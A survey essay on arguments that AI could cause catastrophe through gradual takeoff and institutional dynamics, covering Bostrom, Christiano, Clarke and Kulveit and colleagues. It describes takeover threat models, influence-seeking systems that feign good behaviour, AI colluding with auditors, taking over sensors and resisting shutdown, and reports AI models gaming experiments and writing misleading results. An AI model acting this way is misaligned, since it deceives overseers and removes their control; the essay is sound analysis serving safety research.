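# AI catastrophe arguments that assume slow takeoff and active institutions

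## What a slow takeoff argument grants and what technological determinism means

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity have usually centred on a sudden event. In the familiar version, a laboratory builds a system that improves very quickly, perhaps by redesigning itself, until it is more capable than every person and institution that might restrain it. Its goals differ from those its makers intended, though it may hide this for a while, and it takes control before anyone can organise a response. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual scenario as a relatively sudden loss of human control caused by a jump in AI capabilities or a coordinated betrayal by AI systems.

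One objection to this story is that firms, voters, courts and governments do little before the AI system overruns them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a version of this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They reject "technological determinism", particularly the idea that AI is itself an agent in determining its own future. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, with institutions shaping its course.

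Some writers now argue that a catastrophe could happen even if AI improves step by step and institutions stay active. In their accounts, companies compete, citizens vote and governments legislate, but humanity still loses control of its future. Whether these accounts can fairly be called determinist depends a good deal on what "slow" and "determinism" mean, and people use both words loosely.

### How fast a slow takeoff is

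"Takeoff" means AI's transition from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, gave "slow" a different and more testable meaning in his 2018 post "Takeoff speeds". He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval that ends before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and likewise over an eight-year interval before a two-year one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) compares this pattern with the historical record.

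The definition specifies the order of events but doesn't limit their speed. If output doubles in four years at a steady annual rate *g*, then (1 + *g*)⁴ = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 0.189, or about 19% growth a year. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, and at that rate it takes more than two decades to double. Even in the boom after the Second World War, it grew by only around 5% a year. A "slow" takeoff therefore includes a stretch of growth several times faster than any the world economy has ever sustained, followed by a year in which output doubles. Bostrom would call much of this a moderate takeoff.

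A faster takeoff would have little clear precedent. AI Impacts used estimates of gross world product reaching far back into prehistory to look for cases in which the economy doubled in some number of years without an earlier doubling in four times that number or fewer. It found two apparent cases, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and the other between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, where the records are thin. Nothing since then qualifies, including the Industrial Revolution. This is only modest support for expecting the slower doubling to come first, because the early figures are rough and a new technology need not follow past patterns of growth, and it gives no reason to expect that a slow takeoff would feel slow.

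In a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures takeoff differently, from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. Davidson considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer for this, and the post compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

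Slow takeoff is AI progress whose effects on the world build up over years rather than in one sudden jump. It is slow compared with an overnight takeover but may be extremely fast by any historical standard. If the economy doubled in four years, the length of one US presidential term, a legislature acting at its ordinary pace might pass only one or two major AI laws in that time. Growth figures also may not show who is in control. Kulveit and colleagues think that rising prosperity could mask a shift of economic power away from people.

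### Determinism and social shaping

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. The publisher's description of *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) traces the modern debate on technological determinism to that remark. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes strong and weak forms of determinism. In the strong form, technology develops by its own internal logic and determines what happens to society. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum remains the stronger influence.

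The sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) point out in *Introductory essay* that technological determinism combines two claims that can be separated. The first is that new technologies cause social change. The second is that technology changes for reasons independent of society and then affects it.

MacKenzie and Wajcman illustrate the claim about society with the historian Lynn White's account of the stirrup. A rider with stirrups can strike hard without falling off, which makes mounted shock combat possible. Such combat requires costly horses and armour and years of training, so, on White's account, society reorganised around a landed class of warriors, and feudalism followed. But the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. Among the Franks, other conditions contributed, such as a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth.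 MacKenzie and Wajcman conclude that simple cause-and-effect determinism fails as a theory of history. They are more sympathetic to a "soft" determinism, in which a technology can favour some social arrangements over others in given circumstances.

They object much more strongly to the claim that technology develops from outside society. They argue for the social shaping of technology: institutions, interests and interpretations help determine which technologies people build, how they use them and with what effects. For example, the price of gas light helped determine the design of Thomas Edison's light bulb. Edison had to sell electric light for no more than gas light. Copper wire was a crucial cost, and he could use less of it if the wires carried less current. He worked out from the known laws of electricity that this required a high-resistance filament, and only then looked for a material.

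Social shaping does not guarantee that people get the technology they want. On this view there is usually no single dominant actor, and each one can be under severe pressure. MacKenzie and Wajcman observe that firms in a competitive market must keep innovating to survive, and that military rivalry compels states in the same way. Technical change can then be practically inevitable, for social reasons. This compulsion varies with the institution. MacKenzie and Wajcman contrast it with the Soviet Union, where the classic system rewarded plant managers for meeting short-run production quotas. A new product brought these managers risk and little promise of reward, and they saw larger innovations as a threat.

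This distinction matters in arguments about AI. Someone who holds that AI will displace people because computers just keep improving is a determinist in both of MacKenzie and Wajcman's senses, while someone who holds that firms will hand decisions to AI because their rivals are doing so is giving a social explanation, even if a pessimistic one. Public debate mixes the two. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) gives the example of a 2025 lecture in which US senator Bernie Sanders presented AI as a force acting on Americans and then proposed a 32-hour working week and higher taxes on the wealthy in response. According to the article, scholars of technology mostly favour social shaping, while influential people who speak about AI mostly talk like determinists.

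### Accident, misuse and structure

Analysts of AI risk used to sort harms into misuse, where someone uses AI unethically (a fraudster faking voices, for example), and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways (a self-driving car misreading the road). Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the website Lawfare, objected that this division leads analysts to consider only the last link in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They proposed also studying how technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect what people do with technology, which they called a structural perspective.

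Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. Better engineering might have helped, but as long as the career and market pressures remained, the engineers would still have had a reason to trade safety for a smoother demonstration.

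AI also influences the structure. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state with purely defensive motives might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. If war followed, Zwetsloot and Dafoe would say that AI had raised the risk of it, even if the war involved no AI systems.

Structural risk arises from the incentives and relations among many actors, and no single accident or malicious act need cause it. If the danger would have been about the same had one engineer been more careful or one general less aggressive, the structure explains it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

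The categories overlap. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes. Structural risks can still be avoidable. The article recommends collective action on norms and institutions, and it cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as cases where states held off the dangerous effects of a technology, at least for a time.

### What the gradual arguments concede and conclude

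Among those who argue that AI could cause catastrophe even in a slow takeoff, Kulveit and colleagues concede the most. They grant that AI may advance without a sudden jump in capability. Their argument does not require AI systems to conspire or to seek power in a coordinated way, while some other accounts, including Christiano's, assume more on this point. They also accept that economies, cultures and states now serve human preferences fairly well, and that people steer them by voting, buying, striking and boycotting.

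Their case depends on machines eventually becoming more competitive than people in almost every social role, from office work to government to companionship, so they do not concede that AI stops short of human ability. They grant only that institutions keep working in a limited sense, in that markets still reward whoever produces more cheaply, states still raise revenue and officials still respond to pressure. They dispute whether this activity will continue to serve people. In their example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits instead of its citizens' labour might still hold elections, but it would have much less reason to ensure that its citizens were well represented.

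From these premises, Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity runs a substantial risk of losing its influence over the economy, culture and the state in a way that it could not in practice reverse. They call that outcome an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both human extinction and a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They think gradual disempowerment could end in extinction if, for instance, AI systems outbid people for land and energy. But they would also call a milder case an existential catastrophe, in which people live no worse than they do now but have lost the ability to direct resources towards ends of their own choosing.

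Extinction and comfortable irrelevance both count as existential catastrophes because neither allows a second attempt, though some readers may object to using one term for both. The classification therefore depends on the loss being permanent. If a society hands too much to machines but takes it back forty years later, it has suffered for forty years but has not undergone an existential catastrophe.

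Jedlička thinks these concessions do not remove the determinism. He credits the gradual accounts with including the economy, politics and culture, but complains that these domains only make matters worse. Every feedback loop in the accounts, he says, reinforces the slide towards catastrophe, and nobody mounts any meaningful opposition. A defender can reply that competition is a social force, as MacKenzie and Wajcman would agree, and that Dafoe had already proposed it in 2015 as the mechanism that makes technological determinism true, to the extent that it is true. This reply explains why firms and states might feel unable to refuse AI. It does not yet explain why their citizens, with votes, courts and several years' warning, could not change the terms on which those firms and states compete. If institutions are active throughout but nothing they do could change the outcome, technology may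 still be the only real actor in the argument.

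## How the catastrophe argument moved from sudden capability jumps to institutions

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the best-known statement of the sudden version of AI catastrophe, but he had described a gradual version twelve years earlier in *Existential Risks* (2002). He called sudden extinctions "bangs" and used "whimpers" for cases where an advanced civilisation arises and then develops, gradually but irrevocably, in a direction that destroys nearly everything people value. He listed badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs. In his example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

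The whimper would result from competition between machine minds. They could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them could act far faster than it does among humans. Some would spend part of their resources on activities that bring no competitive advantage, which Bostrom calls "hobbies". Minds without hobbies would grow faster. Suppose both groups started with equal wealth, and the hobbyists' wealth grew by 4% a year and their rivals' by 5%. The rivals would be about 2.6 times as rich after one century and about 120 times as rich after five centuries. If property rights held almost perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they owned, but their share of total wealth would shrink towards zero. If property rights failed, they might die out.

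A tax on the non-hobbyists could correct this, but a society that levied one would lose ground to those without it. Bostrom therefore thought the only solution might be a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

Bostrom's reasoning already contains much of the later institutional argument, including the remedy that fails because of rivalry. But its competitors are inhabitants of a posthuman future, and it barely mentions today's firms and governments. Bostrom put it in an appendix and called it a suggestive narrative, not a proof.

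### What the sudden argument needed

*Superintelligence* (2014) centred on a single AI system. *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, by Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the book's reasoning and what had happened to it since. In his account, the book combined a focus on the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), an assumption that capability would jump, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely.

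The argument depended on the jump in several ways. The jump allowed one system to gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else, which is hard if rivals have systems nearly as good. It ruled out trial and error, because engineers would have no slightly weaker systems to practise on. It also made a "treacherous turn" plausible, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave without being stopped. With gradual progress, less capable systems would presumably try to deceive people and sometimes fail.

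Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the same institute, doubted that such a jump was likely. In a talk to effective altruists, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018), he said the published arguments were not decisive. He developed his criticisms in a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). The classic arguments, he said, tended to begin with a "brain in a box", a phrase he took from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays had made the case before Bostrom's book. In this scenario, AI has little effect on the world for years, and then, within perhaps a day or a month, someone has a system that thinks about as well as a person. Writers had argued at length about whether such a system would quickly become superintelligent, but had said much less about why it would arrive so abruptly. Garfinkel put the chance of a jump as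 large as the classic arguments describe below 10%, though he called the number somewhat made up.

Garfinkel also questioned the idea that people would build a very capable system and then give it a goal. Machine learning developers usually specify a goal or feedback first, which then shapes the system as it becomes more capable. Another common argument held that most possible goals would lead a powerful system to do harm. Garfinkel replied that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, yet nobody expects to fly in such a plane, because the outcome depends on how people choose among the possibilities.

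If progress was gradual, he expected smaller failures to give warning. He mentioned a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be touching the object. But he conceded to Lempel and colleagues that warning is not enough, since people have known about climate change for a long time and still don't handle it adequately. The institutional arguments start from roughly this concession and have to explain why people who can see a problem coming, and have time to act, might still fail to stop it.

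### What later accounts dropped and added

Without a sudden jump in capabilities, it was less clear that the risks were existential. Adamczewski found that Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, had dropped the jump but still saw misalignment as the source of danger. They argued that human values could slowly lose influence once misaligned systems had spread through the economy, but they seemed undecided on whether to call this an "existential risk". Other writers had moved from alignment to misuse, war between great powers, or competition eroding what people value. Those risks don't depend on a jump, but Adamczewski judged that they were rarely existential in scale, and the arguments for them were less detailed than Bostrom's.

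A reader's comment beneath Adamczewski's summary explains how AI systems could determine the future without a sudden jump in capability. A single system would have to be far ahead of the next-best AI to take over, but AI systems in general need only be far ahead of people, and they could get there together and gradually.

The main later accounts can be placed by the premises they changed:

- Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) dropped the sudden jump. It kept misaligned AI systems and added a society that increasingly pursues what it can measure.
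- Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) moved away from the picture of one developer with one system. They added the problem of many people delegating to many systems, where each may serve its owner and the combined result may still be disastrous.
- Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) dropped the need to find a particular AI system to blame. He added processes that would continue even if different firms or machines took over the roles in them.
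- Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) treated the single decisive event as only one route to catastrophe, and added the slow accumulation of smaller harms.
- Kulveit and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement that AI systems seek power in a coordinated way. They added the premise that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them.

Over these six years, the arguments came to assume less about how a particular machine would behave and more about how society would behave. This makes them harder to refute, and perhaps harder to confirm, with a laboratory result.

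In 2018, Garfinkel warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. He said this may be a sign of motivated reasoning. The sequence above partly fits this description, but the gradual version of the argument was in print in 2002, and the newer writers were changing premises that critics had shown to be weak. Garfinkel's own estimate of the chance of an existential accident had also fallen about tenfold by 2020, so the conclusion didn't stay fixed for everyone. He thought the newer arguments were too thin to justify large sums of money, because many consisted of only a few recent blog posts. Some have since become long papers, which meets part of his complaint but doesn't show that their premises are true.

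### The call for a sociotechnical approach

Meanwhile, scholars outside AI safety were objecting that the field was too narrow. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) drew on science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other, to argue that every technological system is political. On this view, making a system safe requires continuing participation by the people it affects, including ways for them to dissent.

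The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, brought the criticism to a wider audience with *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023. They observed that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI.

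A "sociotechnical" approach tries to make safe both the AI system and the people, organisations and rules around it. According to the Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Lazar said at a 2023 workshop that setting goals such as "safety" requires both technical work and an understanding of incentives and power. A sociotechnical inquiry into the Uber crash, for instance, would examine the pressures on the engineers as well as the car's vision system.

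This approach resembles the institutional catastrophe arguments more in method than in conclusions. One can believe that incentives determine whether AI is safe without believing that they are leading to human extinction. Those arguments also did not come from the *Science* article, since Christiano, Critch and Krueger had all published before it. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) records an attempt to bring the two groups of researchers together at the meeting where Lazar spoke.

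Some outside critics remained unpersuaded. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objected that such narratives assume technology always progresses towards "superintelligence" or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at most kinds of thinking. Under that assumption, policy has to adapt to a future it might have prevented. Dropping the sudden jump doesn't answer this objection, because an account can still treat the slow arrival of very capable AI as inevitable.

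### The capability argument continued

The older framing, based on sudden capability jumps, persisted. In April 2025, three months after *Gradual Disempowerment*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional American company automates its own AI research and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. Governments are active throughout, with the United States and China racing and officials arguing over what to do. In one of the two endings, AI takes over and kills humanity, while in the other people slow down and avoid the takeover. But how long anyone has to decide depends largely on how fast AI improves AI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, still extrapolates from measured capabilities, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes.

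The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by Yudkowsky, goes further in *The Problem*, which gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. The computer scientist Boaz Barak objects that arguments of this kind still assume a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that isn't. A reply in the forum discussion *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for runaway self-improvement) is that the threshold may lie in what a system can do without being stopped. Successive versions could improve steadily while hiding the same bad intentions, and the takeover would still be sudden because it would come only once a version was strong enough to act.

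One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum nonetheless has the impression that some people who care most about the distant future once concentrated on preventing extinction and now worry more often about outcomes such as extreme concentration of power. The writer offers both social and intellectual explanations for the shift, but one person's impression is weak evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, combines the capability and institutional framings. It expects very rapid AI progress and lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence alongside takeover by AI itself. The institutional framing has therefore joined the capability framing without replacing it, and the *AI 2027* team has written a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor.

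### Whether slow takeoff is still a forecast

AI capability has so far risen steeply but without a single large jump. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of task that AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts this at about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026, a 1,440-fold increase. Each year's best system improved on systems already in use, much as Garfinkel expected. More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

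If AI could take over AI research, this steady climb might become much faster. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a direct test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and asked them to invent a new training technique. It compared their results with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But Sol's method slowed training, and when running times were similar, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

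Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and wrote up their results misleadingly. Two newer models that had probably learned of the human method in training still couldn't fully match it, which suggests that coming up with the idea and carrying it out were both bottlenecks. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but also that progress has been exceptionally fast. Their test used only one invention, so it can't show how AI would do across research as a whole. The misleading reports are an example of the early, visible deception that Garfinkel predicted. People noticed it because they checked every result, which takes more effort as AI does more of the work.

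Evidence from ordinary work is also mixed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. But *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. These trends are in tension with a forecast that AI will take decades to spread, although using AI every day falls far short of giving it control of a company.

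None of these measures can show that a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense is under way, because his definition concerns world output. Garfinkel forecast gradual progress in 2020, and progress since then has mostly matched his forecast. Kulveit and colleagues assume gradual progress more for the sake of argument, to show that catastrophe doesn't require a sudden jump. A reader can accept that assumption for the sake of argument and still expect AI research to speed up sharply. If it did, one developer might pull far ahead, and the competition among many firms and states that the institutional accounts rely on would matter much less.

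## Christiano's account: measurable goals and AI systems that seek influence

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano tried to replace the usual picture of a sudden AI takeover with one he found more realistic. In the first part, AI makes society very good at pursuing what it can measure, and people slowly lose control over where society is going. In the second, some AI systems turn out to be good at gaining influence, and the gradual process ends in a sudden breakdown. Christiano calls these endings "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang", phrases that recall two of Bostrom's categories from 2002.

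Both parts describe what happens if people fail to solve the alignment problem, which Christiano calls "intent alignment". He told a commenter that his median expectation was for people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he guessed that the risk of failure made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He thought the loss would be close to 100% if people were certain to fail as badly as possible.

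### How a useful measure goes wrong

Christiano expects machine learning to help much more with goals that are easy to measure than with goals that are not. Machine learning is largely trial and error on an enormous scale, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a system and keeps the changes that improve its score. This suits a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search for whatever would win his vote. Trial and error is of little use to a friend who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants. Nobody can score that answer quickly, so the friend has to understand the question. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano thinks AI will strengthen this tendency.

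Another of his examples contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime. Let *C* be the number of crimes and *r* the share of them that reach the official figures, so that reported crime is *R* = *r* × *C*. As long as *r* stays about the same, a fall in *R* means less crime, and *R* is a useful proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. But a police force can lower *R* either by preventing crimes, which lowers *C*, or by discouraging victims from reporting them and officers from recording them, which lowers *r*. Once careers depend on *R*, police are tempted to lower *r*, because that is often easier than preventing crime.

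Police departments have done this without AI. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), a longer study of the first part of Christiano's post, describes CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity. The system also affects officers' pay and promotion. Cities at first became much safer, but officers also began to under-record crimes. One year, the official figures for New York showed an 80% fall in crime, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. If the officers were right, *R* had dropped to 0.2 of its old level and *C* only to 0.6, so *r* had dropped to 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or a third, and two of every three crimes that would once have appeared in the figures were now missing.

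An AI system trained to lower *R* could search through far more ways of doing so than any police chief could. Christiano expects automated law enforcement to end up hiding evidence of its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens into feeling safe. This can happen without anyone intending it, because silencing a victim lowers *R* as much as preventing a crime does. He describes similar failures in other institutions. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they try to use the profits to change the world, their advisers just persuade them that they have succeeded. Laws seem to address real problems while making those problems harder to see.

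People notice and respond. They might add surveys of victims to the official count, for instance, or punish officers who tamper with it. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. But as the world grows more complex, designing them becomes too hard for people. They hand that work to AI as well, which again pursues some measurable target. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives reasons to expect this. AI systems will have seen far more data about their domains than any person, and they will think quickly and be very numerous. At present, putting an AI system to work often requires a person who understands the domain well, but AI may take over that job too.

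In this account, voters still sense that something has gone wrong and push for reform, but they don't know what to ask for. Some states do slow down, and then fall behind their rivals. Educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong, since incomes are rising and events look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone badly wrong.

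### Systems that gain influence by performing well

The second part of *What failure looks like* begins with training, which tries out huge numbers of ways of behaving and keeps whichever score well. A system could do its task because the task is its goal, or because systems that perform well get used and put in charge of more. Both kinds of system could score equally well, so the score wouldn't reveal which kind training had produced.

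Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. One reason to worry is that influence would help a capable system pursue many different goals, and few of these would match what its developers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Even then, if it still understood the goal imperfectly, seeking a little more influence could improve its score as much as understanding the goal better would. He thought it very plausible that such systems would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to avoid them. Researchers have since begun to test this on real models.

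Once influence-seeking systems exist, checking for them can make matters worse. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, then seeming that way becomes the best way to gain responsibility. Christiano calls attempts to suppress these systems "immune systems", and they only work if whoever runs them knows or understands something that the influence-seeking system doesn't. When AI becomes more sophisticated than people, the immune system has to consist of AI too, and that AI may also seek influence.

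Influence-seeking systems spread for much the same reason that corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies do. Whatever tends to expand its own influence will have more influence later, unless competition or deliberate effort holds it back. Early on, the best way for a system to gain influence is to be useful, for example by making money for its owner or giving policy advice sensible enough that officials ask for more.

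Some failures are obvious, such as an automated company disappearing with its customers' money or a law enforcement system seizing resources to avoid being shut down. People understand the general danger but can't tell how large it is, and reducing their dependence on AI would be expensive. If they are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to persuade them to accept that expense.

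The process could end abruptly through what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems go wrong together. While people could still recover from such a failure, an influence-seeking system does better by behaving well, because people would replace it if it didn't. That incentive disappears once recovery becomes impossible. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then trigger the failure. A few systems would misbehave and put others in conditions unlike those they were trained for, causing them to fail too, while frightened people made mistakes of their own. Unlike after an ordinary disaster, people trying to rebuild would share the world with capable systems that they probably couldn't remove. People could also lose control quietly. Generals might issue an order, find that nothing happens, and discover that their emergency response depends on the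 same automated systems.

One commenter doubted the last step because the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they should police one another. The commenter added that every national leader could launch a coup tomorrow, and the world might not recover, but that doesn't make it likely. Another replied that in China's warlord era, many military commanders seized power for themselves without any strong agreement among them. The first commenter still thought such a failure would be hard to bring about if each AI system had about as much power as a company has today, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Christiano doesn't say in the post how concentrated power would be, so this part of his account is incomplete.

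### Why rapid change makes it worse but isn't required

Christiano calls fast takeoff a key risk factor, but adds that he is scared even if people have several years. The first part of his account assumes only that AI gets better at measurable goals faster than at unmeasurable ones. The second assumes that training produces influence-seeking systems and that society comes to depend on them. More time would let people study and perhaps solve these problems, but wouldn't by itself make either go away. If takeoff were fast enough, AI wouldn't have time to spread through the economy, and the same failures would happen inside a single laboratory, much as in the older story.

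Christiano wrote in replies to comments that the gradual period might seem brief to an onlooker, because he expected possibly catastrophic AI only shortly before an explosion in growth. He had focused on that period because people could still change course then. He also conceded that the picture closing the first part, in which humanity spreads through the stars with its values as one force among many, was misleading. A commenter had complained that the post's mild wording led readers, including a journalist at Vox, to think that AI would never take control by force. Christiano agreed that robot armies were important to the second part, and said that by "influence" he had meant control of the military as much as anything.

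### A society that monitors everything

In 2021 Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which no AI system needs a hidden goal. "Outer" refers to a mismatch between what people reward and what they want. Every system in the story tries to produce results that people will judge good in hindsight, because that is what its training rewarded. Christiano assumed that alignment was somewhat harder than he expected and society more competent, and he said the story's outcome was worse than he expected in reality.

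In Christiano's scenario, AI runs factories, makes investments and designs weapons, and since people can't follow its reasoning, they judge it by results. Early on, an AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, an automated factory colludes with its auditors, and in a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the communications so that everything looks fine. People fix each problem by penalising advisers for frauds discovered later, auditing the auditors and watching the city by satellite. The systems learn to avoid anything that might look bad next year. New regulations stop drone attacks, treaties appear to hold, and people become healthier and richer.

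But AI builds and runs more and more of these checks. Eventually people can't tell whether a factory is making widgets or weapons without asking another AI system, which has learned in training to make sure nobody reports trouble. The surest way to get good reports is then to take over the sensors. The AI systems do this too quickly for anyone to detect, and they stop or kill people who would interfere. AI seizes power in this story too, but only as a means of getting good reports.

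A reader asked why an AI inspector wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan. Christiano replied that the plan would have to contain steps that didn't look clearly bad to people even after someone pointed out every catch, perhaps because nobody could afford the experiments needed to check. He called this one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his own view. He thought it fairly likely that AI would have helped people solve the alignment problem by the time it could make such plans.

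### Why people might not take control back

Clarke thought Christiano's post left unclear why the losses in its first part would be permanent, and suggested five reasons:

- Each firm or government gains in the short run by using AI, even if everyone would be better off if all of them held back.
- People who profit from AI lobby against restrictions.
- Nobody can be sure that anything is wrong, because the figures that AI is working to improve all look good.
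- Society forgets how to manage without AI, as it closes most medical and law schools to cut costs.
- AI systems resist correction, since switching them off would lower their scores.

Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, because rivals with guns devastated those without them, and trade did make Māori richer at first. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, which they knew would bring more settlers. Once established, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah called the parallel surprisingly good, and named dependence on AI and resistance by AI as the main reasons to expect a permanent loss. The case shows how reasonable trades can strengthen a future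 opponent. But the British had their own aims and were ready to fight for them, so the parallel fits AI only if AI systems would also turn on people.

Clarke left open how bad the result would be, from people slowly going extinct to people leading worthwhile lives, better than today's, but missing much of what the future could have held. Donald Hobson, another commenter, thought only extinction was a stable outcome, because almost any easily measured goal, pursued hard enough, leads to a world with no room for people.

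### Whether measurement alone could cause a catastrophe

Many objections concern the first part of Christiano's post. In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, one reader doubted that the scenario there was likely enough to worry about, but did not claim to have a decisive argument. Another critic argued that an AI system would have to reason about society roughly as well as people do to suppress surveys and defeat creative opponents over several years. A system that capable could probably also learn to follow vague instructions, as people can. If it still deceived its users, the problem, in this critic's view, would be the familiar one of a capable system with the wrong goals and would have little to do with measurement.

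Christiano answered that he had never meant to describe narrow systems. The AI may understand exactly what it is doing, but people choose which systems to keep by trial and error, and they can only base that choice on results they can check.

The critic then distinguished the easily collected feedback that developers use in training from the far more laborious evaluation that people could carry out once a system was in use, with whole academic fields studying its effects. The critic argued that a system never trained on the later evaluation would have no reason to cheat on it. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the two. He thought developers could train on 10,000 past examples of one-year plans, and would look for whatever training made systems do well on the later evaluation too. He saw a much bigger gap between how things look to people, which both kinds of feedback record, and what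 people really want. The dispute therefore depends partly on what a system trained on results over weeks or months would try to do over years, which Christiano considered an open empirical question.

Another reader went through Clarke's five reasons and argued that none could make the damage permanent unless AI systems sought power. Dependence on AI needn't be fatal if people can still repair the systems. For example, YouTube's recommendation system began by maximising clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback. Christiano came to think that the whimper might end abruptly, when people tried and failed to replace the systems they had deployed, unless they were too disorganised even to put up a fight. He thought such disorganisation fairly likely if a catastrophe happened at all. The first part of his account would therefore need either AI systems that resist people,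 as in the second part, or an explanation of why people never fought back.

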